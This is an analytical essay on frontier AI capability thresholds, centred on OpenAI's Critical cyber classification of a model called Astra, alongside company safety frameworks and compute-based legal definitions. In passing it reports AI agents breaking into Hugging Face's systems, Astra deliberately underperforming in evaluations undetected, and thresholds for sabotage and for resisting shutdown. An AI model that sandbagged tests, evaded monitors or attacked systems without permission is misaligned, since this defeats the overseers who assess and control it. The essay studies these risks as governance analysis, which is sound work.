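On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. This was a weaker claim than saying Astra had crossed the threshold, and the difference affected what OpenAI had to do. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a model only seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI must start working on safeguards. OpenAI's response fell between these two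 requirements. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and continued the rest under closer monitoring.

OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to both the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

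The evidence that followed was fairly strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits. Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public only between June and August. All were in V8, a browser component that runs programs on web pages. Astra did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

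In expert-led assessments, Astra then attacked a browser and an operating system that were both well protected. It found a way for a web page to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. On the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user complete control.

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as the first model at the Critical level. The classification is plausible but required judgement. The threshold refers to "many" critical systems, while the published examples come from browsers and one operating system. The model must also work "without human intervention", whereas OpenAI's summary describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step". A hacker who corrected the model's course once an hour would be intervening without guiding each step. OpenAI may have unpublished evidence, and withholding details of working attacks is sensible,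 but outsiders cannot check the classification from what it has published.

The safeguards had to stop criminals from misusing Astra and Astra itself from attacking something without permission. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more often. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, it refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for Sol. A monitoring system can also stop the model mid-task. OpenAI at first limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

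With these measures in place, OpenAI judged the remaining risk low enough and released the model on 3 September. Crossing the Critical threshold delayed Astra's release and restricted its use.

OpenAI had defined the ability and set the threshold almost sixteen months before it needed them, which is a strength of the approach. But the framework set no standard for safeguards at the Critical level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had criticized the company for not working out how to respond to Critical abilities. On 18 August, eleven days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical, OpenAI was still promising to revise the framework. It therefore had to decide what would be safe enough with a finished product awaiting that decision.

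### What the companies' thresholds count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, also sets separate thresholds, but several concern different abilities. The table paraphrases the two companies' thresholds and what each company commits to do when a model crosses one.

| Threshold | What it counts | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Giving a novice meaningful help to make a known biological or chemical threat | Strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release |
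| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
| OpenAI, hacking, High | Removing the bottlenecks that limit attacks, for example by automating them | As for biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use |
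| OpenAI, hacking, Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack | A halt, as for biology |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, High | Having the effect of a very good mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Strong security |
| OpenAI, self-improvement, Critical | Fully automating AI research | A halt, as for biology |
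| Anthropic, known weapons | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Filters on the model's answers, tests of those filters, and protection against theft |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same protections over a wider range of uses, and advice to policymakers |
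| Anthropic, sabotage | Being trusted, well connected and devious enough that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | Public reports on the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Anthropic, automated research | Replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Research into extreme security, monitoring of all critical AI development, and outside review |

None of these Anthropic thresholds is specifically for hacking, the field in which OpenAI judged Astra most dangerous. A model could also cross Anthropic's sabotage threshold without any change in its abilities if a company gave it access to sensitive systems.

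Where the two companies track the same ability, they cut it at different points. Anthropic counts AI progress as dramatically faster if a year brings as much as two years would have brought before. If progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind AI by 9 each year, doubling its rate means multiplying it by 9 × 9 = 81. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, for several months in a row. Suppose AI systems made research three times as fast. Anthropic's threshold would be behind them, while on this measure OpenAI's would still be some way off. (OpenAI has a second, earlier sign of the same threshold, which is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.)

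Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is similar in form. The company calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and before releasing a model that has reached one, it reviews the argument that the model is safe. The framework's third version added harmful manipulation to the list of dangers and expanded the company's plans for models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them or shut them down. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment* describes both changes but mistakenly credits them to OpenAI. OpenAI had made the opposite choice about manipulation in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from its own framework. It argued that the problem needs solutions across society and does not meet its criteria for severe harm, and it continued to restrict political uses of its products outside the framework.

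### Known weapons and novel ones

*CB Threat Models* summarizes Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, so the model's classification depends on what "novel" means.

The word is not always clear. Suppose a model helped a team make a known pathogen with one small change. Two biologists could agree about every property of the pathogen and still disagree about whether it was a new weapon or a variant of a known one. A threshold that depended only on that distinction would give them no way to settle the disagreement.

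Anthropic has tried to avoid this by describing the help the model gives. To reach its threshold, a model must enable a well-resourced team to do what would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. In footnotes, Anthropic adds that the team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, that there might be hundreds of such specialists, and that "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapon must be able to cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. The team must also be able to use the model's help to carry out the whole project, from design to use.

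This is a much better threshold than the bare word "novel", because testers can ask specialists which parts of a project only they could do, then check whether the model can do those parts. It is still hard to test, because nobody can responsibly let a team carry out the whole project. Testers have to examine parts of it and judge whether success at those parts would mean success at the whole. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold on 26 May to more closely match the danger it had in mind, so verdicts from before and after that date may not be comparable.

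Whether a model is classed as CB-1 or CB-2 matters less than the labels suggest. Anthropic already protects CB-1 models against misuse, and it would extend the same protections to more uses of a CB-2 model. Its recommendations to the whole industry differ much more, from precautions against opportunistic theft of a CB-1 model to security that would probably defeat even well-funded thieves for a CB-2 model. Anthropic does not promise to follow these recommendations if other developers don't.

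OpenAI also draws the boundary in a different place. A model that could make a known, regulated biological agent from start to finish without human help would be Critical under OpenAI's framework, which covers "regulated or novel" threats. That ability alone would not place the model at Anthropic's CB-2, because the weapon would not be new.

### Risk tiers in the European Union

The European Union has tied this kind of threshold to law. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Code names four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; hacking; and harmful manipulation. For each, a signatory must define measurable "systemic risk tiers" based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that its own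 model has not reached.

Each company therefore still sets its own tiers, but it can no longer leave out manipulation just because it doubts the danger is severe enough. For a model like Astra, the requirement to have a tier in reserve would also mean that OpenAI had to define a hacking tier above Critical if High and Critical were its only two.

OpenAI describes how it complies with European and Californian law in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which acknowledges that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that the document covers events that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. An attack that destroyed $20 billion of property and killed nobody would be covered, but would fall well short of the hundreds of billions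 of dollars in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could therefore find a model's risk acceptable under the Preparedness Framework and still have to address it under the Frontier Governance Framework.

### Acting before anyone agrees on AGI

The main argument for separate thresholds is that a system can become dangerous before it is AGI on anyone's definition. Brockman, for example, thought AGI had arrived with Astra, while Goertzel, who had used the same model, thought it had not. Both could still accept that Astra can break into a well-protected browser. If OpenAI's safeguards had depended on deciding whether Astra was AGI, the company would have had to settle that dispute first or leave the model without safeguards while people argued.

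A low enough general threshold would also have caught Astra, but it would have caught many harmless models too, because abilities do not all rise together. Nor can a developer use a general score to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI isolated its test systems from the internet because it was worried about hacking. Isolation does little about a model that helps people make weapons, which needs filters on its answers about biology.

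A threshold for one ability is also easier to justify to the people it burdens. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on whether a new ability changes an existing balance, such as the one between attackers and defenders in computer security. A company can use evidence about attacks and defences to dispute a claim that its model changes that balance, but it would find it much harder to produce evidence against a claim that its model was too intelligent.

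### Abilities that are not on the list

A framework built on a list of dangers protects people only against the dangers listed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. A danger that nobody can yet measure is not tracked closely, however severe it might be, and a harm that builds up slowly may not meet the requirement that it be immediate or impossible to remedy.

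OpenAI partly addresses this problem by keeping a second list of "research categories" for abilities that do not yet qualify for its main list, such as an AI acting alone over long periods or surviving and copying itself without human help. The company studies these abilities and may move them to the main list later. It is also hard to see how a company could enforce a threshold for an ability it cannot measure. But neither list will include a danger that nobody has thought of.

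A combination of abilities can also be dangerous. A model that writes only mediocre exploits might still break into a company if it is very good at persuading employees to reveal their passwords. It could fall below the threshold on separate tests of hacking and persuasion. The best response is to test whether the model can complete the whole attack, by whatever means. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy, for example, covers a whole sequence of actions, including tricking people where necessary. Anthropic's sabotage threshold likewise combines a model's abilities with the trust and access people have given it. Such tests are more realistic, but they cost more, and there are far more combinations of abilities than anyone could test.

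OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, when no model had been classified as Critical. That a serious incident happened below the top threshold lends the objection some support. OpenAI believes the safeguards it used at the time for released products would have prevented the break-in. If so, the threshold may have been set correctly, and the failure was that those safeguards did not cover the environment in which OpenAI was testing the agents.

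OpenAI's response was broader than its thresholds required. In August, OpenAI said it now monitors all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This is in effect a general capability level, defined by comparison with an existing model. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was reviewing models and safeguards at each stage, from research to internal use to release. Measures such as cutting the training computers off from the internet give some protection against abilities that are not on any list.

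At the end of the year OpenAI went further and proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a single general measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words, so lower is better. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed a set limit.

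A general limit could cover a model whose particular dangers nobody had foreseen, which a list of specific dangers cannot do. However, perplexity is a weak basis for such a limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at hacking while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. On present evidence, a general limit seems more useful alongside thresholds for hacking and weapons than in place of them.

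### Tests that miss what a model can do

A threshold depends on tests to detect when a model has crossed it, and those tests may underestimate the model. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving out repeated attempts can greatly understate what a model can do. If a model writes a working exploit in 10% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The 88% is the relevant figure when an attacker can easily check whether an exploit works, because the attacker can discard the failures.

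A model might also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. In the company's alignment tests overall, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. Even so, the finding weakens any conclusion that rests on a low score. The conclusion that Astra is Critical in hacking still stands, because a model cannot fake a working exploit by holding back.

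OpenAI replies that it treats any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and that it reassesses models as testing methods improve. Its announcement of 7 August shows this in practice. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards when it could no longer rule out that Astra had the dangerous ability, without waiting for proof. This puts the burden of proof on those who claim that a model is safe.

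The drawback is that tests eventually can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not formally crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such conclusions required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic now says that it cannot specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead, but concedes that companies may have very different ideas of a good argument. This is a considerable retreat from the original if-then commitments, whose appeal was that a company would decide what to do before it had a model to sell.

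### Thresholds that developers write and revise

The companies that write these thresholds also test the models, judge the results and earn money from releasing them. Aguilera Briones found the same arrangement when he audited AI companies' thresholds. In Astra's case, OpenAI decided both that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the company's promise does not commit it to much because it does not specify how sure it has to be that safeguards work.

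Companies can also change their rules in response to competitors. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards only if it publicly admits doing so, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remains more protective than the rival. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it was still more protective. Anthropic has made a similar change. It used to commit to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did, but it now separates its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

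Anthropic argues in its defence that a company that stops alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. The argument is serious but also convenient for a company that wants to continue. It supports a common rule for all developers better than it supports letting each revise its own. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion, since it thinks third parties should ultimately decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

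A developer can revise its policy in good faith. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and some of the changes were clear improvements. An earlier version could be read as referring either to twice as much AI progress or to researchers who were twice as productive. Doubling the work that goes into research need not double the progress that results, and Anthropic clarified that it meant twice as much progress. People who measured temperature also had to correct their instruments as they went along, but they did not usually stand to lose billions of dollars over a high reading. An AI developer can, which is a good reason to have someone else approve changes.

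Thresholds that a company writes for itself can still restrain it. OpenAI applied a rule from April 2025 to Astra, its most valuable new model, publicly gave it the worst classification, and accepted delays and complaints from customers. A company that treated its framework purely as publicity would probably have found a reason to classify it as High instead. One case does not show that OpenAI would do the same under greater commercial pressure, or that other companies would.

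### Whether the definitions have only moved

Thresholds for single capabilities do not require a definition of intelligence, but they depend heavily on how narrower terms are defined. "Uplift", for instance, means the extra help a model gives someone, so its size depends on what that person could have done without the model. OpenAI measures the help its model gives a novice against a baseline of the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline.

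If 5% of novices could complete a harmless laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 8% with a chatbot from 2023 and 12% with a new model, the new model would more than double the 2021 success rate but raise the 2023 rate by half. Neither company gives a number for how large an increase must be to count as "meaningful" or "significant". Both are right to measure from a fixed year, though. If they compared each model with the one before it, a series of small increases could add up to a great danger without any model crossing the threshold.

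The word "autonomous" causes similar trouble, as the two descriptions of Astra's independence show. Testers can reduce the problem by recording how often a person steps in and what that person contributes. A rule could then allow, for example, two corrections in an eight-hour attack. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but developers and inspectors could apply it the same way.

Setting thresholds for one capability at a time still requires definitions, but of narrower terms than intelligence, and this is a worthwhile change. People who disagree about "uplift" can agree on a baseline year and run a trial, and those who disagree about "novel" can ask specialists which steps only a specialist could perform. The operational definitions they need for this can be wrong about one danger without affecting the rest. A definition of intelligence would have to work for every danger at once, and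 the people who dispute it often disagree about what evidence would count.

The advantage is smallest for automated AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost, and one of OpenAI's signs is an agent that surpasses human research scientists. Research draws on reasoning, memory, planning, judgement and cooperation, so a test of whether a model can do all of it comes close to a test of general intelligence. Companies can measure narrower signs, such as how fast their models improve, but they have to decide how much of the improvement is due to AI and how much to extra staff or computing power. If a developer announces that it has crossed this threshold, people will probably argue about it much as they now argue about AGI.

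## How laws decide which AI systems they cover

A company that sets thresholds for its own models knows which systems they cover, but a legislature has to describe the systems it wants to regulate in terms that also apply to developers it has never heard of. AI laws in force seldom define intelligence. They describe what a system does with its inputs, list the uses that need supervision, or set a threshold for the amount of computation used in training.

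### Definitions that leave intelligence out

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that the EU's AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of an "AI system". *Article 3*, a page of the Commission's online guide to the Act, defines this as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. The current version of the OECD's recommendation on AI, which dates from 2023 and is not legally binding, uses nearly the same words. The main American definition, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), became law in January 2021 and follows the OECD's 2019 text. It covers a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people have set.

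| | EU AI Act | OECD (2023) | US, 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Explicit or implicit | Explicit or implicit | Defined by humans |
| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations, decisions | The same | Predictions, recommendations, decisions |
| What the system does with its input | Infers how to generate outputs | The same | Perceives, abstracts what it perceives into models, and uses them to formulate options |
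| Autonomy and adaptation | Some degree of autonomy; may adapt after release | Systems vary in both | Not mentioned |

None of these definitions refers to thought or human ability. The word "infers" is the main limit on what the EU's definition covers. A thermostat takes in a temperature, pursues an objective and makes a decision that affects a room, so it would be an AI system if those were the only requirements. It is excluded because it follows a rule that a person wrote in advance, rather than inferring what to do.

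The Commission excludes some more capable systems for the same reason. One of its examples is a chess program that assesses positions by fixed rules of thumb, without learning from data. Deep Blue, which worked largely this way, might not count as AI under EU law, even though Morris and colleagues ranked it above 99% of skilled adults at its task. A mediocre spam filter that had learned from examples probably would count.

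In a 2018 law meant to coordinate the Department of Defense's work on AI, the US Congress came closer to defining intelligence. The law's definition of AI has five parts, one of which covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators by Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026), criticises this definition as so broad that it might include ordinary recommendation software. The breadth did little harm while officials used the definition to organise budgets and appoint someone to oversee AI, but it became a problem when other drafters copied the definition into rules that needed a clear boundary. The 2021 definition dropped the comparisons with humans.

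The newer definitions of AI leave out intelligence, but they can still become outdated. The American definition does not mention generating content, because Congress wrote it before ChatGPT. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot writing a poem is covered because it predicts each next word, or that it is not covered because a poem is not a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. The OECD added "content" to its definition in 2023. It also stopped requiring that humans define a system's objectives, since a system may acquire objectives in training that nobody wrote down.

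Careful readers can also disagree about a definition that is already in force. The law firm Freshfields lists the ability to learn while in use as a requirement for an AI system under the EU Act, but the Act provides only that a system "may" adapt. A company that followed the firm's reading could wrongly conclude that a product that doesn't learn while in use is exempt.

These definitions can be loose because they decide very little by themselves. Most of the AI Act's duties depend on what people use a system for. Its list of high-risk uses includes a program that ranks job applicants, however simple its methods, but not a far more capable program that suggests chess moves. Adams and colleagues observe that terms that accompany the definition of AI, such as "high-risk", often determine who has which duties. They suggest that legislators sometimes don't need to define AI at all, because a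 law against discrimination in hiring can apply whether a person, a spreadsheet or a neural network rejected the applicant.

Defining coverage by use also protects a law from changes in technology. Early American telecommunications law was based on calls that each occupied a dedicated circuit, and officials later struggled to classify networks that sent data in separate packets. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill first introduced in Congress in 2019, instead refers to systems that make or support important decisions. That wording did not need revising for ChatGPT, though the bill has not become law, so no court has tested it. But regulating uses works only once somebody has put a system to use, so it does not help an official who wants a developer to check before release whether a model can help people make weapons.

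### "Significant generality"

For that purpose, the AI Act has a separate category, the general-purpose AI model. *Recital 97*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls for a clear distinction between these models and AI systems, for legal certainty. The model is the trained network, while a system also includes the parts that let people use it, such as a chat window. The same model may therefore be part of a tutoring app, a legal assistant and a program that ranks job applicants.

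To count as general-purpose, a model must show "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of different tasks competently. This requirement is the closest the Act comes to AGI, and it has some of the same problems. Judging whether a range of tasks is wide requires some way of counting tasks, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grades of generality also lack. The Act also sets no standard for "competently". Adams and colleagues point out that the Commission has not explained the word, and that incompetence among humans is often a reason for regulation.

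In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that largely replace this judgement with a test. A model is normally general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate either language, or images or video from text. The Commission singled out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which lets them do more kinds of task than other models can.

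The test has exceptions. A model that passes it is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow range of tasks. The Commission's examples include a model that transcribes speech and one that sharpens images, however much computing power went into them. A model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if it is clearly general. The amount of computing power and the type of output settle ordinary cases, and officials can return to the vague phrase in the Act when the test gives an absurd result. Combining an operational definition with a looser idea of its purpose is sensible, but a developer near the boundary cannot be completely sure whether a model is general-purpose.

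The Act does not define "AI agent", but the European Commission considers the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover this new kind of product without an amendment.

### Counting the operations

A second threshold in the AI Act has more serious consequences. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Following the Code of Practice, which includes risk tiers, is one way to show compliance.

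Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute with a rule of thumb:

> training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

- Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- Tokens are the pieces of text that the model learns from, each usually a word or part of one.
- The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The model uses about two to make its prediction, and the training program uses about four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.

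Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold and a little over a third of 10²⁶, the threshold in several other laws. A model of this size would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens and 10²⁶ after about 41 trillion.

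The example shows why training compute appeals to lawmakers. It has two advantages that no test of intelligence has. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so the total can be predicted months before anyone can test the finished model. An inspector can later compare the reported total with the number of chips, how long they ran and how much electricity they used.

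Compute is also expensive, so a high compute threshold excludes small companies. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored California's law, wanted to regulate only a few well-resourced companies and their most advanced models. The EU had used a similar threshold for websites, imposing special duties on platforms with at least 45 million users a month.

An executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 made the figure of 10²⁶ prominent. The order was aimed at models that might help people build weapons, attack computers or evade human control, but it used compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. It set a lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, since a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

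### One model under four laws

Suppose a developer now trains a model with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows whether the model would fall in each law's category for the largest models.

| Law | Compute line | What else affects coverage | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The Commission can add models below the line, and developers can contest the presumption | Yes, unless its developer wins an exemption |
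| South Korea's Framework Act and its decree | 10²⁶ | The model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity | No |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Amendments brought the law close to California's | No |

The EU has the most elaborate procedure. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and it may learn this well before training ends. With the notification, it can argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. Under the 2025 guidelines, this argument must be about the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission is not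 convinced, the duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. It considers evidence such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. A developer that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. In the EU, therefore, the threshold determines whether the developer or the Commission has to make its case first, and the final decision can depend on what the model can do.

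In South Korea, a model must meet three conditions to be covered, and the training compute threshold is only one of them. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could still fall outside the category if competitors' models had since overtaken it. This avoids burdening developers of models that no longer stand out, but an ageing model may be just as useful to a criminal as when it was new.

California's law, SB 53, is simpler. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. Developers of these models must disclose information about how they manage risk. SB 53's definition has no equivalent of the EU's power to add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A state agency reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes to the legislature.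 New York's law uses the same figure and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The bill in Congress to ban superintelligence also contains a compute threshold.

The EU guidelines and SB 53 also differ on small models derived from large ones. Through distillation, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the compute. Technology's Legal Edge reads the EU guidelines as treating a smaller variant as general-purpose if the model it came from was. Adams and colleagues think SB 53 would not cover a distilled model that stayed below the compute threshold.

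### How twenty jurisdictions define what they regulate

Most governments have not set a compute threshold. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from places without a leading AI developer, including the EU, South Korea, Japan, Britain, Brazil and Kenya. Only 42 of these documents, including just five of the 20 that are legally binding, define general-purpose AI or something similar, such as generative AI.

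More than two thirds of the 52 definitions the researchers found do not mention generality, meaning the ability to do a variety of tasks. Twenty-seven define "generative AI", and only eight define "general-purpose AI". Drafters seem to find it easier to describe what a model produces than how broad its abilities are. One odd result is that Singapore's framework covers a small tool that generates pictures but not a model with broad abilities that generates no content.

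Many of the binding rules work without a definition because they apply to people an authority already supervises. A financial regulator can require the banks it licenses to check their AI suppliers without deciding which models are general-purpose. A criminal court can punish someone for making a sexual image of a child whatever kind of model produced it. But these rules have limited reach. The bank's regulator has no authority over the company that trained the model, and a reporting duty written for data breaches may not apply to an AI failure that exposes no data.

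Duties on the companies that build models follow a different pattern. Schwab and colleagues found binding, economy-wide duties of this kind in only two places, the EU and South Korea. These are also the only two that define the category by a property of the model itself, using a compute threshold. California, which the study did not cover, has done much the same. All three did so without defining intelligence. Three cases are too few to prove that a legislature must define what it regulates before it regulates developers, but the connection makes sense. A law that reaches companies nobody yet supervises has to give them some way of knowing that it applies to them.

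Schwab and colleagues use the gap between the 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ compute thresholds to show that a company selling in several countries faces more than one test of whether its model is covered. They think better shared definitions would do more than another law to align national rules, though they present this as a judgement, not a finding. Two governments with different compute thresholds could agree on one number, but it is harder to see how they would align a compute threshold with a rule that covers systems by the kind of content they generate.

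The study has limits. The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately instead of at random. They also built their account of general-purpose AI partly from the EU Act, so it is unsurprising that the EU's definitions fit it best. Finally, they recorded what documents require, which may differ from what officials enforce. An expert told them that companies in Japan treat a ministry's guidance as an order.

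### How well compute stands in for ability

A compute threshold is useful only if models above it tend to be more capable or dangerous than models below it. Larger training runs have generally produced better models, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months over the previous decade. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

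DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so the rule of thumb applies to the smaller number. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. That put it well below the EU's line, while Llama, released five months earlier, was well above it. DeepSeek nevertheless reported that its model did better than Meta's on most of the benchmarks it tried.

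Even within one company, the more capable model can use less training compute. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. OpenAI had found that further training after the main run could improve a model greatly, and that this was quicker with a smaller model. GPT-5 was clearly more capable, but a compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought training compute would probably rise again with GPT-6.

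Lawmakers have partly accounted for computation used after the main training run. SB 53 includes it in the total, and the preamble to the EU Act also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. But this makes the total harder to check, because a model may generate thousands of attempts at a problem during reinforcement learning, and an outsider cannot work out how many from the number of parameters and the size of the original data set. Inspectors therefore have to rely more on the developer's records.

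Neither law counts the compute used to run a finished model when deciding whether the model is covered, although that compute can make a large difference to the results. An attacker who has a model attempt an exploit 20 times is much more likely to get one that works than an attacker who tries once. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. For a model with 405 billion parameters, 20 attempts of 100,000 tokens each would take about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a ten-millionth of what its training took.

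### A first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. They argue that officials should then use tests of the model itself to decide what precautions it needs. Compute suits the first stage because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, and Heim and Koessler think no other proposed measure works as well.

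Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, doubts that compute is a good enough proxy for risk. She argues that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly, and that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that much smaller models outperformed within a year. If lawmakers use compute at all, she would prefer a threshold that changes with the models being released, and an index that combines compute with other evidence of risk.

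DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5, which both appeared after Hooker's essay, support much of her criticism because they weaken the link between compute and ability. But they do not refute Heim and Koessler, who never claimed that the filter would rank models correctly. A filter fails when it misses models that need attention, and all four laws' thresholds would very likely have caught GPT-6 Astra, the most worrying case of 2026. OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, but TNW reported that the company used more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is a reasonable guess for recent chips, together they would pass 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

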